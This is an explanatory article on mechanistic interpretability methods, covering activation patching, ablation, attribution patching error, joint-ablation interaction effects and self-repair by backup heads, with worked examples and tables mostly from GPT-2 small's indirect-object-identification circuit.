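Restoring patches tend to miss relevant components, since one component can rarely recover the behaviour of a whole run, while corrupting patches tend to flag too many. A smaller difference between the prompts reduces both problems, because the corrupted run is missing less information and a corrupted activation causes less unrelated disruption in the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend such small differences for exploring, when a researcher patches one component at a time to form a hypothesis. To confirm the hypothesis, they recommend using prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle and applying corrupting patches to all the components outside it.

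### Reading a heatmap

Researchers usually plot the results as a heatmap, with a row for each layer, a column for each token position and colour showing the recovery score. Some of the pattern comes from the choice of prompts rather than the model.

If the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", it differs from the clean prompt only at the tenth token. Attention heads cannot attend to later tokens, so the two runs are identical at the first nine positions, and patching there has exactly zero effect. The columns for those positions are therefore blank, even though the model needs the names at the start of the sentence.

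If the map shows patches of the whole residual stream, two of its bright spots are also guaranteed. Restoring the stream at the tenth token before layer 0 turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one, so the score is 1. Restoring the stream at the last position after layer 11 also scores 1, because the model computes its next-token logits from that vector alone. Between these two points, attention heads must move the information from the tenth position to the last, because no other component can move information between positions.

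Much of this movement in GPT-2 small happens in layers 7 and 8. Wang and colleagues found four "S-inhibition heads" there that move information about the repeated name to the last position. The name movers, which are heads in layers 9 to 11, then use this information to attend to the other name and copy it to the output. Zhang and Nanda restored the clean values of the four S-inhibition heads in corrupted runs and got a score of 1.04, which is full recovery. The name movers' attention also returned almost to its normal pattern.

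In GPT-2 small, earlier heads detect that a name has repeated, and later heads retrieve the right name. The heads in layers 7 and 8 score highly because they carry the earlier heads' results to the last position, so we can't conclude from this score that the model solves the task in those layers. A bright spot in the middle of a heatmap is good evidence that information passes through that layer and position, but it doesn't show that the model computed the information there.

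Maps of the residual stream need particular care because a bright cell at layer 9 may reflect something that layer 7 added. To find the layer responsible, a researcher can look for the row where the score changes, or patch the output of each attention layer and MLP separately.

### How the metric changes the result

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the metric matters by repeating part of the search for the IOI circuit. They replaced the second "John" with "Mary" in 500 prompts and restored one head at a time, at all positions. Using the logit difference, they detected seven of the 13 heads in the circuit's five main groups, including three of the four S-inhibition heads. Every head they detected belonged to the published circuit, but they missed two of the three name movers. When they changed the first two names instead, they found all three with almost every version of the method. The choice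 of prompts therefore caused these misses, so a low score in one sweep is weak evidence that a head is unimportant.

Probability did slightly worse than the logit difference because it did not detect the harmful head 11.10. The correct name had so little probability left in the corrupted run that a head would have had to remove at least nine tenths of it to be detected.

A stronger corruption makes the problem worse. With three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the original name has a probability of only 0.0005, so a harmful head has almost no probability left to reduce. Measuring probability then missed both heads that work against the right name, 10.7 and 11.10, which the logit difference still detected.

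Zhang and Nanda tested only restoring patches, and this floor mainly affects patches in that direction. A corrupting patch starts from the clean run, where the right name has an average probability of 49%, so that probability can rise or fall a long way.

The metric can also change where in the network a behaviour appears to be. On factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", Zhang and Nanda patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family, in groups of five neighbouring layers. The total effect at the last token of the subject was 4.33 times the total effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. The evidence that the model retrieves facts at the last subject token therefore looks much weaker when measured by logit difference.

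Heimersheim and Nanda show a similar shift between layers in a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium. The rank of the right answer jumps at around layer 15, where its logit overtakes those of the last competitors. Its probability jumps at around layer 17, although the logit difference rises only modestly there. The log-probability then levels off, because it cannot rise much further once the answer is the model's top guess. A researcher who looked only at rank or only at probability might call layer 15 or layer 17 decisive, although the logit difference builds up more gradually.

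### Patching and ablation are different operations

It is tempting to treat patching as a more refined kind of ablation, so that the two should agree on which components matter. Simple algebra shows why they need not. Suppose a component adds c(x) directly to the logit difference on prompt x, with no later layer responding to it, and let m be its average contribution over some reference prompts. The changes in a run on the destination prompt d are then:

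patching from source s: c(s) − c(d)

zero ablation: −c(d)

mean ablation: m − c(d)

Patching measures how a component's contribution differs between two prompts, while zero ablation measures its absolute contribution on one of them. The hypothetical examples below use the clean run as the destination for the patch and average over only the two prompts.

| Contribution on clean prompt | Contribution on corrupted prompt | Effect of corrupting patch | Effect of zero ablation | Effect of mean ablation |
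|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | −3 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 3 | +3 | 0 | +1.5 |

The component in the first row looks the most important under zero ablation and irrelevant under patching. Every mean-ablation effect here has the same direction as the patching effect but is half as large.

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) states the same contrast between patching and zero ablation, and measures it on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model with 28 layers. The task was again IOI, with five pairs of names. For each pair, an automatic search tried restoring patches on 364 components (336 heads and 28 MLPs) and built up a set of six that together recovered as much of the clean behaviour as possible. Khemais then set those six components to zero and compared the two effects.

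| Names | Recovery from restoring the six components | Gap between patching effect and ablation effect | Difference between the two prompts that remained after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary/John | 1.000 | 0.678 | 24.5% |
| Alice/Bob | 0.963 | 0.489 | 22.4% |
| Sarah/Tom | 0.999 | 0.546 | 16.8% |
| Anna/Mike | 1.000 | 0.852 | 76.1% |
| Lucy/Sam | 0.673 | 0.224 | 39.6% |

The gaps range from 0.224 to 0.852, but they would be close to zero if patching and ablation measured the same thing. The smallest gap comes from the pair on which patching recovered the least, so it does not indicate good agreement.

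In Anna/Mike, the most instructive case, restoring six components brought back the clean behaviour completely. Setting those same components to zero still left 76.1% of the model's original difference between the two prompts, so the model had other ways to reach the answer.

The exact sizes of the gaps deserve less weight because they come from five name pairs in one model and, as Khemais notes, the theory does not predict a particular value. Khemais also used zero ablation, and mean ablation might have given smaller gaps. The algebra also applies to GPT-2 small, but the Qwen results do not show how large the gap would be there.

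### Patching a direction inside a component

A component's activation can carry several pieces of information at once, each in its own direction. Some researchers therefore patch only one direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. If u is the destination activation, v is a direction of length 1, and p and q are the amounts of v in the source and destination activations, the result is:

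patched activation = u + (p − q) × v

This can produce an activation that the model has on neither prompt, and can make a component look important when the model does not use it for the task.

For example, a small linear model takes an input x, which is either 1 or −1, and should output x. It stores three numbers, (x, x, 0), and outputs the first plus twice the third. The output depends on x only through the first number. The second is a copy of x that the output doesn't use. The third would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always 0.

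Suppose a researcher patches from x = −1 into x = 1 along a direction made of equal parts of the second and third numbers. The stored numbers change from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, −1), and the output becomes 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1. The patch fully flips the answer without changing the number that the model normally uses, because it transfers the variation in the unread copy to the dormant number.

If the second and third numbers form a separate component, patching that whole component exposes the illusion. The patch copies in what the component actually contained on the other prompt, and the dormant number was 0 on both prompts. The component therefore changes from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), and the output stays at 1.

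Researchers found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used gradient descent to find a direction in the layer 8 MLP that would change the model's answer when patched between prompts where the repeated name comes first and prompts where it comes second. This MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but is not part of the IOI circuit. Patching the direction lowered the logit difference by about 1.3, while patching the MLP's entire activation raised it by about 0.4, so the two results imply opposite conclusions about whether the MLP helps.

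About half of the direction had no effect on the rest of the model, because the MLP's output matrix discards it. Patching only the other half reduced the effect by a factor of about 3.3, as the toy model would predict. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect in an MLP with random weights. Such a direction therefore depends less on what the MLP has learned than on the MLP's position between two groups of heads that pass information from one to the other.

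Whether this counts as an illusion depends partly on the definition, since the direction does change the output. But a localisation claim concerns what the model does without the intervention, and there the MLP contributed little. The method can also give sound results. The same researchers found a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that changed the answer about 80% of the time, and further tests showed that it worked mainly through the name movers and their backups. An effect that appears when one direction is patched but vanishes when the whole component is patched is a reason for suspicion, especially in the middle layers, where many components lie between heads that communicate.

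### Attribution patching and its error

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component. That is manageable for 144 heads, but GPT-2 small also has 36,864 MLP neurons, and larger models have far more of everything. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score would change if each activation changed slightly. If a is the activation in the destination run, a′ is the one from the source run, and M is the score, then:

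exact effect = M(a′) − M(a)

estimated effect = (gradient of M at a) · (a′ − a)

The estimate needs only one run on each prompt and one backward pass, but it assumes that the score changes linearly from a to a′.

Attention often breaks this assumption. Suppose a later head splits its attention between two names, and the correct name's attention score is 4 below the other's. The softmax gives the correct name a weight of 0.018. A patch that raises its score by 8 brings the weight to 0.982, a change of 0.964. Before the patch, however, the weight rises by only 0.0177 per unit of score, so the gradient predicts a change of 8 × 0.0177 = 0.14. This estimate is almost seven times too small because the softmax was nearly flat where the gradient was taken.

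Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured such errors against exact patching. They averaged the absolute errors over the five heads with the largest true effects, then divided by the range of true effects. They also tested a correction that uses curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes along the path. This correction can be applied once or in several smaller steps.

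| Method on GPT-2 small | Error on IOI | Error on greater-than |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 18.07% | 44.06% |
| With one curvature correction | 12.00% | 33.80% |
| With the correction in five steps | 2.97% | 23.33% |

Zhang and Wang corrupted the IOI prompts by swapping the names, but for greater-than they replaced one token with a random one from the vocabulary. The 44.06% figure may therefore not apply to a carefully matched pair of years. The score in both tasks was the log-probability of the correct token.

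Most heads have much smaller errors than this. In a broader test of GPT-2 small, the median relative error for attention heads was 5.1%. This figure is not on the same scale as those in the table, but it suggests that only a minority of heads have large errors. Zhang and Wang trace the errors mainly to how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and find that the curvature in GPT-2 small changes less sharply for later heads, which have fewer layers after them. Heads in the early and middle layers therefore benefit most from the correction.

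Head 4.11 shows how this can affect a localisation claim. Exact patching on IOI gave it an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4, at 0.174, and ranked the head 27th. The single correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Researchers often screen all the components with attribution patching and then patch the most promising ones exactly, but a shortlist of the top 20 heads from attribution patching would have left out head 4.11.

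Zhang and Wang propose flagging suspect estimates by the size of the curvature correction relative to the original estimate, which can be computed without exact patching. They treat values above 0.3 as suspect, and head 4.11 had a value of 1.32. For neurons or large models, researchers can use this ratio to decide which estimates to check. For the attention heads of GPT-2 small, exact patching takes so little compute that there is little reason to rely on the estimate for claims about particular heads.

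## Evidence from joint interventions: subadditive and superadditive effects

Suppose that ablating either of two attention layers alone lowers the logit difference by 1.5. Ablating both might lower it by 3, 1.5, or 5, depending on how the layers interact. The single ablations can't distinguish these cases, so measuring the interaction requires intervening on both layers in the same run.

### Defining the interaction

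Let D(A) be the drop in the average logit difference when a researcher ablates component A, D(B) the drop for component B, and D(A, B) the drop when the researcher ablates both. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

interaction = D(A, B) − [D(A) + D(B)]

A negative interaction makes the effects subadditive, and a positive one makes them superadditive. For restoration, the same formula applies to gains in the logit difference instead of drops. (Khemais's cross-layer interaction study uses the word for something else, the gap between patching and ablating the same components.)

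Rearranging the formula makes it easier to interpret:

interaction = [D(A, B) − D(B)] − D(A)

The part in brackets is the damage from ablating A when B is already ablated. A therefore matters less without B if the damage is subadditive, and more if it is superadditive. Swapping A and B doesn't change the interaction, so we can't use it to tell which component comes first.

Testing pairs can also miss interactions within larger groups. If any one of three components is enough for the behaviour, ablating one or two of them does nothing, so every pair has an interaction of zero. The damage appears only when the researcher ablates all three.

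### Three idealised cases

Suppose the logit difference is 3 when A and B both work and 0 when both are ablated. There are three simple ways in which they could produce it:

- **Independent parts:** A adds 2, B adds 1, and neither affects the other.
- **Parts in series:** A works something out and B passes it on to the output. No other route carries it.
- **Interchangeable parts:** either one can supply the full 3, and having both adds nothing.

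In the table, restoration starts with both parts ablated and lets one or both work normally again.

| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Intervention | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Ablation | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Independent | Restoration | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| In series | Ablation | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| In series | Restoration | 0 | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| Interchangeable | Ablation | 0 | 0 | 3 | +3 |
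| Interchangeable | Restoration | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

When two components work in series, ablating either one breaks the chain, so ablating the other as well does no further damage. Interchangeable components seem unimportant in single ablations because each can compensate for the loss of the other, as GPT-2 small's backup heads partly do for the heads they replace.

Subadditive ablation effects do not prove that the parts form a chain. In Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit where C needs signals from both A and B, A and B work in parallel, but ablating them gives the same numbers as the series circuit in the table. Heads in the same layer cannot take input from each other, so subadditivity between them could reflect a joint requirement but not a chain.

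All three cases also assume that both parts help. Suppose A determines where B attends, and B lowers the logit of the right name by 2. Ablating A, B or both raises the logit difference by 2, so the damage is −2 in each case. The interaction is the joint damage minus the sum of the individual damages, or −2 − (−4) = +2. A chain that ends in a harmful component therefore has superadditive ablation effects, and its interaction has the same sign as that of interchangeable parts.

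### Why the sign reverses for restoration

Let LD(1, 1) be the logit difference with both parts working, LD(0, 1) the value with only A ablated, LD(1, 0) the value with only B ablated, and LD(0, 0) the value with both ablated. For ablation:

interaction = [LD(1, 1) − LD(0, 0)] − [LD(1, 1) − LD(0, 1)] − [LD(1, 1) − LD(1, 0)]

= LD(0, 1) + LD(1, 0) − LD(1, 1) − LD(0, 0)

For restoration, every gain is relative to LD(0, 0):

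interaction = [LD(1, 1) − LD(0, 0)] − [LD(1, 0) − LD(0, 0)] − [LD(0, 1) − LD(0, 0)]

= LD(1, 1) + LD(0, 0) − LD(1, 0) − LD(0, 1)

Each result is the negative of the other. The proof holds whatever the components compute, but both experiments must use the same four runs, so only A and B may change.

Ordinary activation patching meets this condition only roughly. A restoring patch starts from a corrupted run, in which many components besides A and B have also changed, so A and B can have a different effect than they would in an otherwise intact model.

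The sign does not always reverse. In a chain from A to B, the saved clean output of B already includes A's effect, so patching B alone recovers the full 3. Patching A alone also recovers 3, because B then recomputes its output from a clean input. Patching both still recovers only 3, so the interaction is 3 − (3 + 3) = −3, the same sign as for ablation.

If C instead needs both A and B, only patching both recovers anything, and the interaction is +3. When ablation effects are subadditive, restoring patches can therefore help distinguish a chain from a joint requirement.

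### A worked example with layers 5 and 7

In a hypothetical example, ablating attention layer 5 lowers the metric by 1.2 logits, ablating layer 7 lowers it by 1.5, and ablating both lowers it by 1.8. The separate drops add up to 2.7, so the interaction is −0.9. When layer 7 is already ablated, ablating layer 5 lowers the metric by only another 0.3.

A likely explanation is that layer 7 relays most of what layer 5 contributes. To test it, the researcher ablates layer 5 while holding layer 7 at its clean output, which is a form of path patching. If the cost falls from 1.2 to 0.3, the missing 0.9 passed through layer 7. The numbers then fit together as follows:

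| Contribution to the logit difference | Size | Lost when ablating layer 5 | Lost when ablating layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From layer 5, bypassing layer 7 | 0.3 | yes | no |
| From layer 5, through layer 7 | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| From layer 7, independent of layer 5 | 0.6 | no | yes |

The three contributions add up to the joint effect of 1.8. The sum of the individual effects is higher because it includes the 0.9 twice.

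If ablating layer 5 still has an effect of 1.2 with layer 7 held at its clean output, the relay explanation is wrong. If the effect falls to 0.7, the relay accounts for 0.5 and the other 0.4 needs another explanation. The test covers every route from layer 5 into layer 7, including routes through the MLPs of layers 5 and 6, so it doesn't show that any head in layer 7 takes its input directly from layer 5.

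### Other causes of subadditive damage

A floor in the metric can make independent components look connected. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and two independent components each add 3 to the logit difference. Their effects on the logit difference are exactly additive, but their effects on the probability of the right token depend on where the model starts:

| Logit difference before ablation | Probability before | After one ablation | After both | Sum of single losses | Joint loss |
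|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% | 90.5 points | 49.8 points |
| 6 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 50.0% | 9.0 points | 49.8 points |

Starting from a probability of 50%, the loss looks strongly subadditive because the probability cannot fall below zero. Starting from 99.8%, the same components look strongly superadditive because a single ablation barely changes a probability so close to 1. Calculating the interaction in logits addresses this problem. Even a logit difference can flatten out when little performance remains, so repeating the experiment with partial ablations, such as moving each output halfway to its mean, is a useful check. An interaction caused only by a floor disappears when performance under joint ablation stays well above that floor.

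Normalisation can have a similar effect. Ablating one component changes the size of the residual stream, so the normalisation before each later layer and before the unembedding rescales every other component's output differently. Two otherwise independent components can then interact, making their joint effect subadditive or superadditive. To check for this, the researcher saves the normalisation factors from the intact run and reuses them in the ablated runs. If the interaction disappears, it came from the rescaling.

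The damage from two ablations may also partly cancel. If layer 7 normally corrects for something layer 5 writes, ablating layer 5 alone leaves a correction for something that is no longer there, and ablating layer 7 alone leaves layer 5's output uncorrected. Ablating both removes the mismatch. Joint damage smaller than the larger of the two single-ablation effects suggests cancellation, since ablating a second helpful component should not repair the damage from the first. The researcher can also repeat the test with a different replacement value. Damage from a mismatch depends on the value used, whereas information that the second layer only relays should be lost under any replacement that removes it.

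### Synergy and redundancy among ten IOI heads

A single signed score for each pair of components can hide how the components interact. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a function that outputs 1 when an odd number of its three binary inputs are 1. Both outputs are equally likely until all three inputs are known. Some standard interaction scores assign zero to every pair, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs. Aghilar and colleagues therefore report synergy and redundancy separately.

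They applied this to ten heads of the IOI circuit, six of them in the middle layers. They switched each head between its normal output and its mean output over 30 sentences with unrelated names, and ran all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. They scored each combination by the average logit difference on 30 IOI prompts, and repeated the experiment with five random selections of prompts.

Aghilar and colleagues calculate each pair's restoration interaction in all 2⁸ = 256 on/off settings of the other eight heads. The pair's synergy is the largest positive value, and its redundancy is the size of the most negative value. Because only two heads change within a setting, the sign reversal holds exactly, so synergy corresponds to subadditive ablation and redundancy to superadditive ablation.

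| Roles of the two heads | Pairs | Mean synergy | Mean redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Name mover and S-inhibition | 12 | 0.203 | 0.166 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

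Several of these results match the published circuit. The previous-token head, 4.11, copies information about each token to the next position. The induction head, 5.5, uses that information to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The two should therefore act in series, and their interaction is pure synergy. The duplicate-token head, 3.0, detects the repeated name in a different way, but both it and 5.5 send output to the S-inhibition heads. This makes 3.0 and 5.5 partly interchangeable, and their interaction is pure redundancy.

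Synergy and redundancy are extremes over 256 settings, so they can exaggerate how much a pair interacts under normal conditions. A pair's synergy may come from one unusual combination of ablated heads, and the same pair can score highly on both measures, as the name movers do. Small values mean little, because the standard deviation across the five selections of prompts is only known to be below 0.1.

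The paper is also inconsistent in places. One passage says that redundancy dominates in pairs with the same role, while another says that such pairs are mildly synergistic among the S-inhibition heads. The second description is consistent with the ten-head figures. The paper also names heads 5.5 and 7.3 as the most synergistic pair, with synergy 0.193 higher than redundancy, but the average difference for the four pairs of that type is 0.380, so at least one other pair must be more synergistic. The broad contrast between the synergistic and redundant pairs is more reliable than the ranking of individual pairs.

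The effect of a single head varies just as much with which other heads are working. When the other nine heads are ablated, restoring head 4.11 changes the logit difference by −0.02, but in the most favourable setting it adds 0.44. Head 8.6 adds 0.47 on its own and up to 1.82 when the right heads are working. Aghilar and colleagues conclude that ordinary patching overlooks heads such as 4.11, 9.9 and 10.0. However, they calculate their single-head score by restoring one head while the other nine are ablated. A name mover such as 9.9 can hardly select the right name when all four S-inhibition heads are ablated. Ablating the same head in an otherwise intact model is a different test and may still detect its effect.

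When the analysis was extended to all 26 heads of the circuit, synergy (0.148) and redundancy (0.158) became almost equal for pairs of S-inhibition heads. Synergy exceeded redundancy in 204 of the circuit's 325 head pairs.

The strongest redundancy that Aghilar and colleagues single out in the larger set is between the S-inhibition heads and the two heads that work against the right name, 10.7 and 11.10. On average, redundancy exceeds synergy by 0.877 for these pairs. The two groups are not interchangeable, because the effect of 10.7 and 11.10 changes sign with the state of the other heads. Restored alone, they raise the logit difference by 1.05 and 1.17, but in the least favourable setting they lower it by 2.02 and 1.53. A plausible reason is that the S-inhibition heads direct them to the right name, which they then suppress. A chain like this, ending in a harmful component, would give the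 same sign as redundancy.

### Joint ablation of a community of heads

A larger joint ablation in GPT-2 small shows how much the sign can depend on how a researcher divides the components. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang who was first author of the IOI study) grouped heads using only the model's weights. The method measures how closely the directions one head writes line up with those a later head reads, then divides the resulting network into communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's main induction heads, which are in layers 5 to 7.

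To test this community, Wang used prompts with 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The first block is unpredictable, but a model that can copy should predict the second block well. The score, which is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second, was 12.40 for the intact model. Wang replaced each ablated head's output with its average over prompts and positions, and compared each set of heads with five random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer.

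| Heads ablated | Number | Share of copying score lost | Median for matched random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The rest of the community | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Head 4.11 and the rest | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

Ablating head 4.11 alone causes a 1.9% loss, and ablating the other 24 heads without it causes a 13.5% loss. These sum to 15.4%, but ablating all 25 heads together causes a 72.9% loss, so the effect is strongly superadditive. The 13.5% figure is uncertain, since ablating one of the matched random sets caused a 36.1% loss, but even 36.1% plus 1.9% is only 38.0%, far below 72.9%.

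Part of the excess could come from the metric. The intact model's loss on the second block is only 0.21, so small amounts of damage may barely raise it until they accumulate. If we treat the average loss as the loss on a single token, adding the two effects in log-odds and converting back gives a rough expected joint effect of about 20%. Most of the interaction therefore seems to be real. It is consistent with some of the 24 heads being able to stand in for 4.11, though the experiment doesn't identify which ones.

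The interaction between the five induction heads and the other 25 heads has the opposite sign. Their separate effects add up to 133.7%, while the joint effect is 94.7%, an interaction of −39.0 points. But the effect can hardly exceed 100%, because at that point the model predicts the copied block no better than the random one. This limit accounts for at least 33.7 of the 39.0 points. The result is compatible with heads in series, but it is weak evidence for them, because the limit would produce most of the interaction even if the heads were otherwise independent.

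Dividing the community into three parts switches the result again, this time to superadditive. Ablating the five induction heads, head 4.11 and the remaining 24 heads separately produces reductions that total 76.2%, less than the 94.7% from ablating the whole community together. Wang calls such non-additivity the signature of redundancy, which is a reasonable description of the superadditive results but doesn't fit subadditive ones.

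The limit is not a problem in the same experiment on GPT-2 medium. Ablating its five induction heads caused a 4.7% drop and ablating the rest of the community caused a 75.4% drop. These sum to 80.1%, but ablating them all together caused a 93.4% drop. In Pythia-160m, a model from another family, the community contained three of the five main induction heads. Ablating those three caused an 18.5% drop and ablating the rest of the community caused a 92.1% drop, yet ablating the whole community caused a drop of only 86.2%. That this is smaller than the drop from ablating the rest alone suggests that some of the damage cancelled out. However, the difference is small for a model in which ablating matched random sets caused a median drop of 27.4%.

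### Windows of layers against sums of single layers

Joint restoration can also make an effect look more concentrated than single-layer results suggest. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of locating factual recall in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, but the same question arises when patching several neighbouring attention layers at once.

They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the subject. In one version, they restored the clean outputs of several neighbouring MLPs together, at the last token of the subject. In the other, they restored each MLP separately and added up the gains over the same range of layers. With probability as the metric, the highest value in the middle layers was larger for joint restoration every time:

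| Layers in the window | Peak for joint restoration relative to the peak for summed single layers |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

Restoring a single layer produced only a weak peak, at layer 15. The ratios indicate superadditive restoration, but they compare the highest point of each curve, so they do not measure the exact interaction for any particular window.

Measuring effects in probability probably explains some of this. If two independent components each add 3 logits and the logit difference starts at −6, restoring one raises the probability of the right token by 4.5 percentage points, while restoring both raises it by 49.8. But the peak for joint restoration was typically at least 20% higher across the various metrics, window sizes and types of corruption, so the result did not depend on probability alone.

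Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons why restoring a window of layers can have a larger effect than the sum of restoring each layer alone. Restoring the whole window may stop corrupted information from passing between the layers inside it, which restoring one layer cannot do, or the layers may jointly carry out a step that none of them can complete alone. If the layers formed a simple chain, the effect would be subadditive, because a clean output from any layer would already contain the results of the earlier ones. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first and treating a window's effect as a property of the whole window. For example, a peak for layers 13 to 17 is not evidence that layer 15 is responsible.

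### When subadditive ablation is taken for redundancy

Some studies interpret subadditive ablation effects as a sign that components can replace one another. For example, Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer to tell whether a jet, a spray of particles from a collision, came from a top quark or from a lighter quark or gluon. They identified six important attention heads and set them to zero, one at a time and in all 15 pairs.

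Masking two redundant heads together should do more damage than the sum of their single effects. When only one is masked, the other partly compensates, which reduces the damage from each single ablation, but neither can compensate when both are masked. The paper instead argues that this compensation makes the joint damage smaller than the sum.

The table lists some of Rai and Ganguly's pairs. The single-head damages are derived algebraically from the sums they report. Head 0.1 means head 1 of layer 0.

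| Heads | Single damages | Joint damage | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 1.51 and 0.73 | 0.73 | −1.51 |
| 1.0 and 1.3 | 0.74 and 1.50 | 0.74 | −1.50 |
| 1.1 and 1.3 | 0.64 and 1.50 | 0.64 | −1.50 |
| 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.74 and 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.74 |
| 0.1 and 1.3 | 1.51 and 1.50 | 2.57 | −0.44 |
| 0.1 and 1.0 | 1.51 and 0.74 | 1.94 | −0.31 |
| 0.2 and 1.3 | 0.73 and 1.50 | 2.25 | +0.02 |

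The first four pairs each consist of two heads in the same layer. Rai and Ganguly treat the three largest of these interactions as the strongest redundancies. In all four pairs, ablating both heads does the same damage as ablating the less damaging head alone. None of the three idealised cases would produce this result. Ablating both heads would do damage equal to the sum of the single damages if the heads were independent, more than that sum if they were interchangeable, and at least as much as ablating the more damaging head alone if they were in series.

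If the damage from two heads partly cancelled, the joint figure could fall below the larger single figure. But it would be a remarkable coincidence for it to match the smaller one in every same-layer pair. A simpler possibility is that the joint runs masked only one of the two heads. Rai and Ganguly mask a head by setting its scaling factor to zero. If masking a second head in the same layer restored the first head's factor, the results would look exactly like these. This is only a guess, but the four figures are poor evidence of redundancy either way.

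Rai and Ganguly also point out that heads 0.1 and 0.2 have very similar average outputs, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. This makes redundancy plausible, but it doesn't establish that one head can compensate when the other is ablated.

The pairs from different layers are easier to explain. Head 0.1 has a negative interaction, between −0.31 and −0.44, with each of the four later heads in the circuit. In separate path-patching tests, it also had the largest effects on those heads' outputs, between 1.19 and 1.45. Head 0.2 had smaller effects on them, between 0.85 and 0.90, and its interactions with them range from −0.18 to +0.02. The match between path-patching effects and interactions is only approximate, since head 0.1 affects head 1.1 most but has its largest interaction with head 1.3. Still, the results are consistent with heads that act partly in series. Rai and Ganguly also describe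 the circuit this way elsewhere, with head 0.1 as the main source of the signal and the heads in layer 1 relaying it.

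## How later components compensate for an ablation

Later components can partly offset an ablation, so an important layer may look dispensable. Three mechanisms of this self-repair are known. Backup heads contribute more, components that lower the correct answer's logit lower it by less, and layer normalisation scales up what remains.

### Comparing direct and total effects

Self-repair is easiest to detect in a layer that writes straight to the logits. The researcher multiplies the layer's output by the unembedding, using the normalisation factor from the intact run. This gives the direct effect, d. Ablating the layer then gives the total drop, D, and the difference between the two is what the later components made up:

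compensation = d − D

If a layer adds 2.0 to the logit difference and ablating it costs only 0.5, changes further on have made up 1.5.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared each layer's direct effect on the output with the effect of ablating it, in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and scored the logit of the model's top token relative to the average logit. To ablate a layer, they replaced its output with its outputs from 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, ablation lowered the score by less than the direct effect, even though it removes that contribution and may disrupt later layers too. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers.

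In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more, while the other attention layers barely changed. Several later MLPs normally lowered the top token's score, and they lowered it less after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues call these examples largely anecdotal, and on average the compensation was only partial. DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so the compensation cannot be a result of training with parts missing.

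Subtracting the total effect of ablating a head from its direct effect works poorly as a measure of self-repair in GPT-2's middle layers, which act mostly through later heads. Suppose a layer 7 head has a direct effect of 0.1, and ablating it has a total effect of 0.4 that would have been 1.0 without self-repair. The subtraction gives 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, although later components compensated for 0.6.

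### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The IOI circuit has three main name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. Wang and colleagues documented eight backup heads in layers 9 to 11 that contribute more when the main ones are ablated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* set the outputs of the three main heads to zero and recorded each head's direct contribution to the logit difference before and after.

| Source | Intact model | Main name movers ablated | Change |
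|---|---|---|---|
| Three main name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight documented backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

According to the paper, the backups kept the loss down to 0.28. But its figures show that the other 133 heads shifted by about as much as the eight backups did. Those heads include 10.7 and 11.10, which reduce the model's preference for the right name, so part of the shift is probably a weakening of that effect. The 133 may also include undocumented backups, since heads 11.1 and 11.6 behaved like backups in a separate analysis in the paper.

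Ablating the groups together shows how much the single ablations missed:

| Heads ablated | Sum of single losses | Joint loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three main name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |
| Random set of the same size | not stated | not stated | about 1 |

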